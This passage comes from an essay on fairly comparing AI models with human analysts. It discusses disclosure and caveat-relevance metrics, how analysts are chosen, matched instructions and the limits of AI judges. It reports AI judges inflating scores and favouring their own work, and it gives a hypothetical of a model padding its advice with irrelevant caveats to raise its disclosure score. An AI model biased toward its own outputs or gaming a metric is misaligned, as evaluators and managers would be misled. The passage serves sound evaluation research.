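| Disclosure rate | 70 of 200 (35%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Caveat relevance | 70 of 100 (70%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |

The model has become nearly as good as the analysts at disclosure. But almost four in five of its caveats are now irrelevant, and a manager would have to read them all to find the ones that matter. If a study published only the first row, the developer would get credit for a change that made the advice worse.

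### Unfair comparisons

The result could also depend on study design choices that have little to do with either side's judgement, most obviously comparing a quick chat reply with a polished report. A 150-word reply has no room for the assumptions that an analyst can set out over 20 pages. If the subscription firm would otherwise ask a colleague for a quick opinion, researchers should compare the model's reply with that opinion.

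File format may matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons when the work was plain text and 46% when it was a PDF. Some of that difference probably comes from the tasks, since different occupations use different formats.

The choice of analysts can also decide the result. In Haque and colleagues' study, Firm A's analysts scored 2.84 overall and Firm B's scored 1.96. That gap was larger than the one between either firm and the best agent. GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks to the full set. They are a good standard to aim for, but they may be much better than the adviser a small firm could hire. Researchers should pick analysts at random from the people such a firm would use, and report how much they vary.

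If researchers keep only the cases that a model fails, the comparison will unfairly favor the analysts. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* similarly questions how well professional tasks still represent ordinary work after reviewers have made them harder with the help of AI.

An AI judge shouldn't be the only one scoring the answers. As described earlier, it can pass an answer that picks one reading of a vague question without saying so. It can also distort the gap between models. Arnal and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4-Pro ranked answers much as people did, but gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while people gave them 4.14 and 3.04. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five AI judges' scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. Some judges also favour their own work, as GPT-4 and a Cohere model did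 when scoring recommendations in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026).

A June 2026 version of GDPval uses a panel of three models to grade answers, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. All three could miss the same unstated assumption, so it is safer to have people score a sample of both human and model texts, and to use an AI judge for the rest only if it agrees with their scores on both kinds of text.

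The model and the analysts should also get the same instructions. Suppose that telling the writers to list their assumptions raises the model's disclosure rate from 35% to 65% and the analysts' from 60% to 75%. The analysts lead by 25 points if neither side gets the instruction and by 10 if both do. If only the model gets it, the model leads by 5 points, and if only the analysts get it, they lead by 40. Researchers should test both sides with and without the instruction, to see what a manager would get from a plain request and how much the extra sentence would add. Haque and colleagues gave their agents detailed outlines drawn from the analysts' own reports, which may have improved the agents' scores for assumptions.

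Analysts in the comparison may use AI to write their answers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found signs of AI writing in some analysts' reports after their research platform added AI tools, although the statistical evidence was weak. Researchers could supervise the analysts while they write to prevent this. They could also add a third group of analysts who use AI openly, since consultants may work that way in practice.
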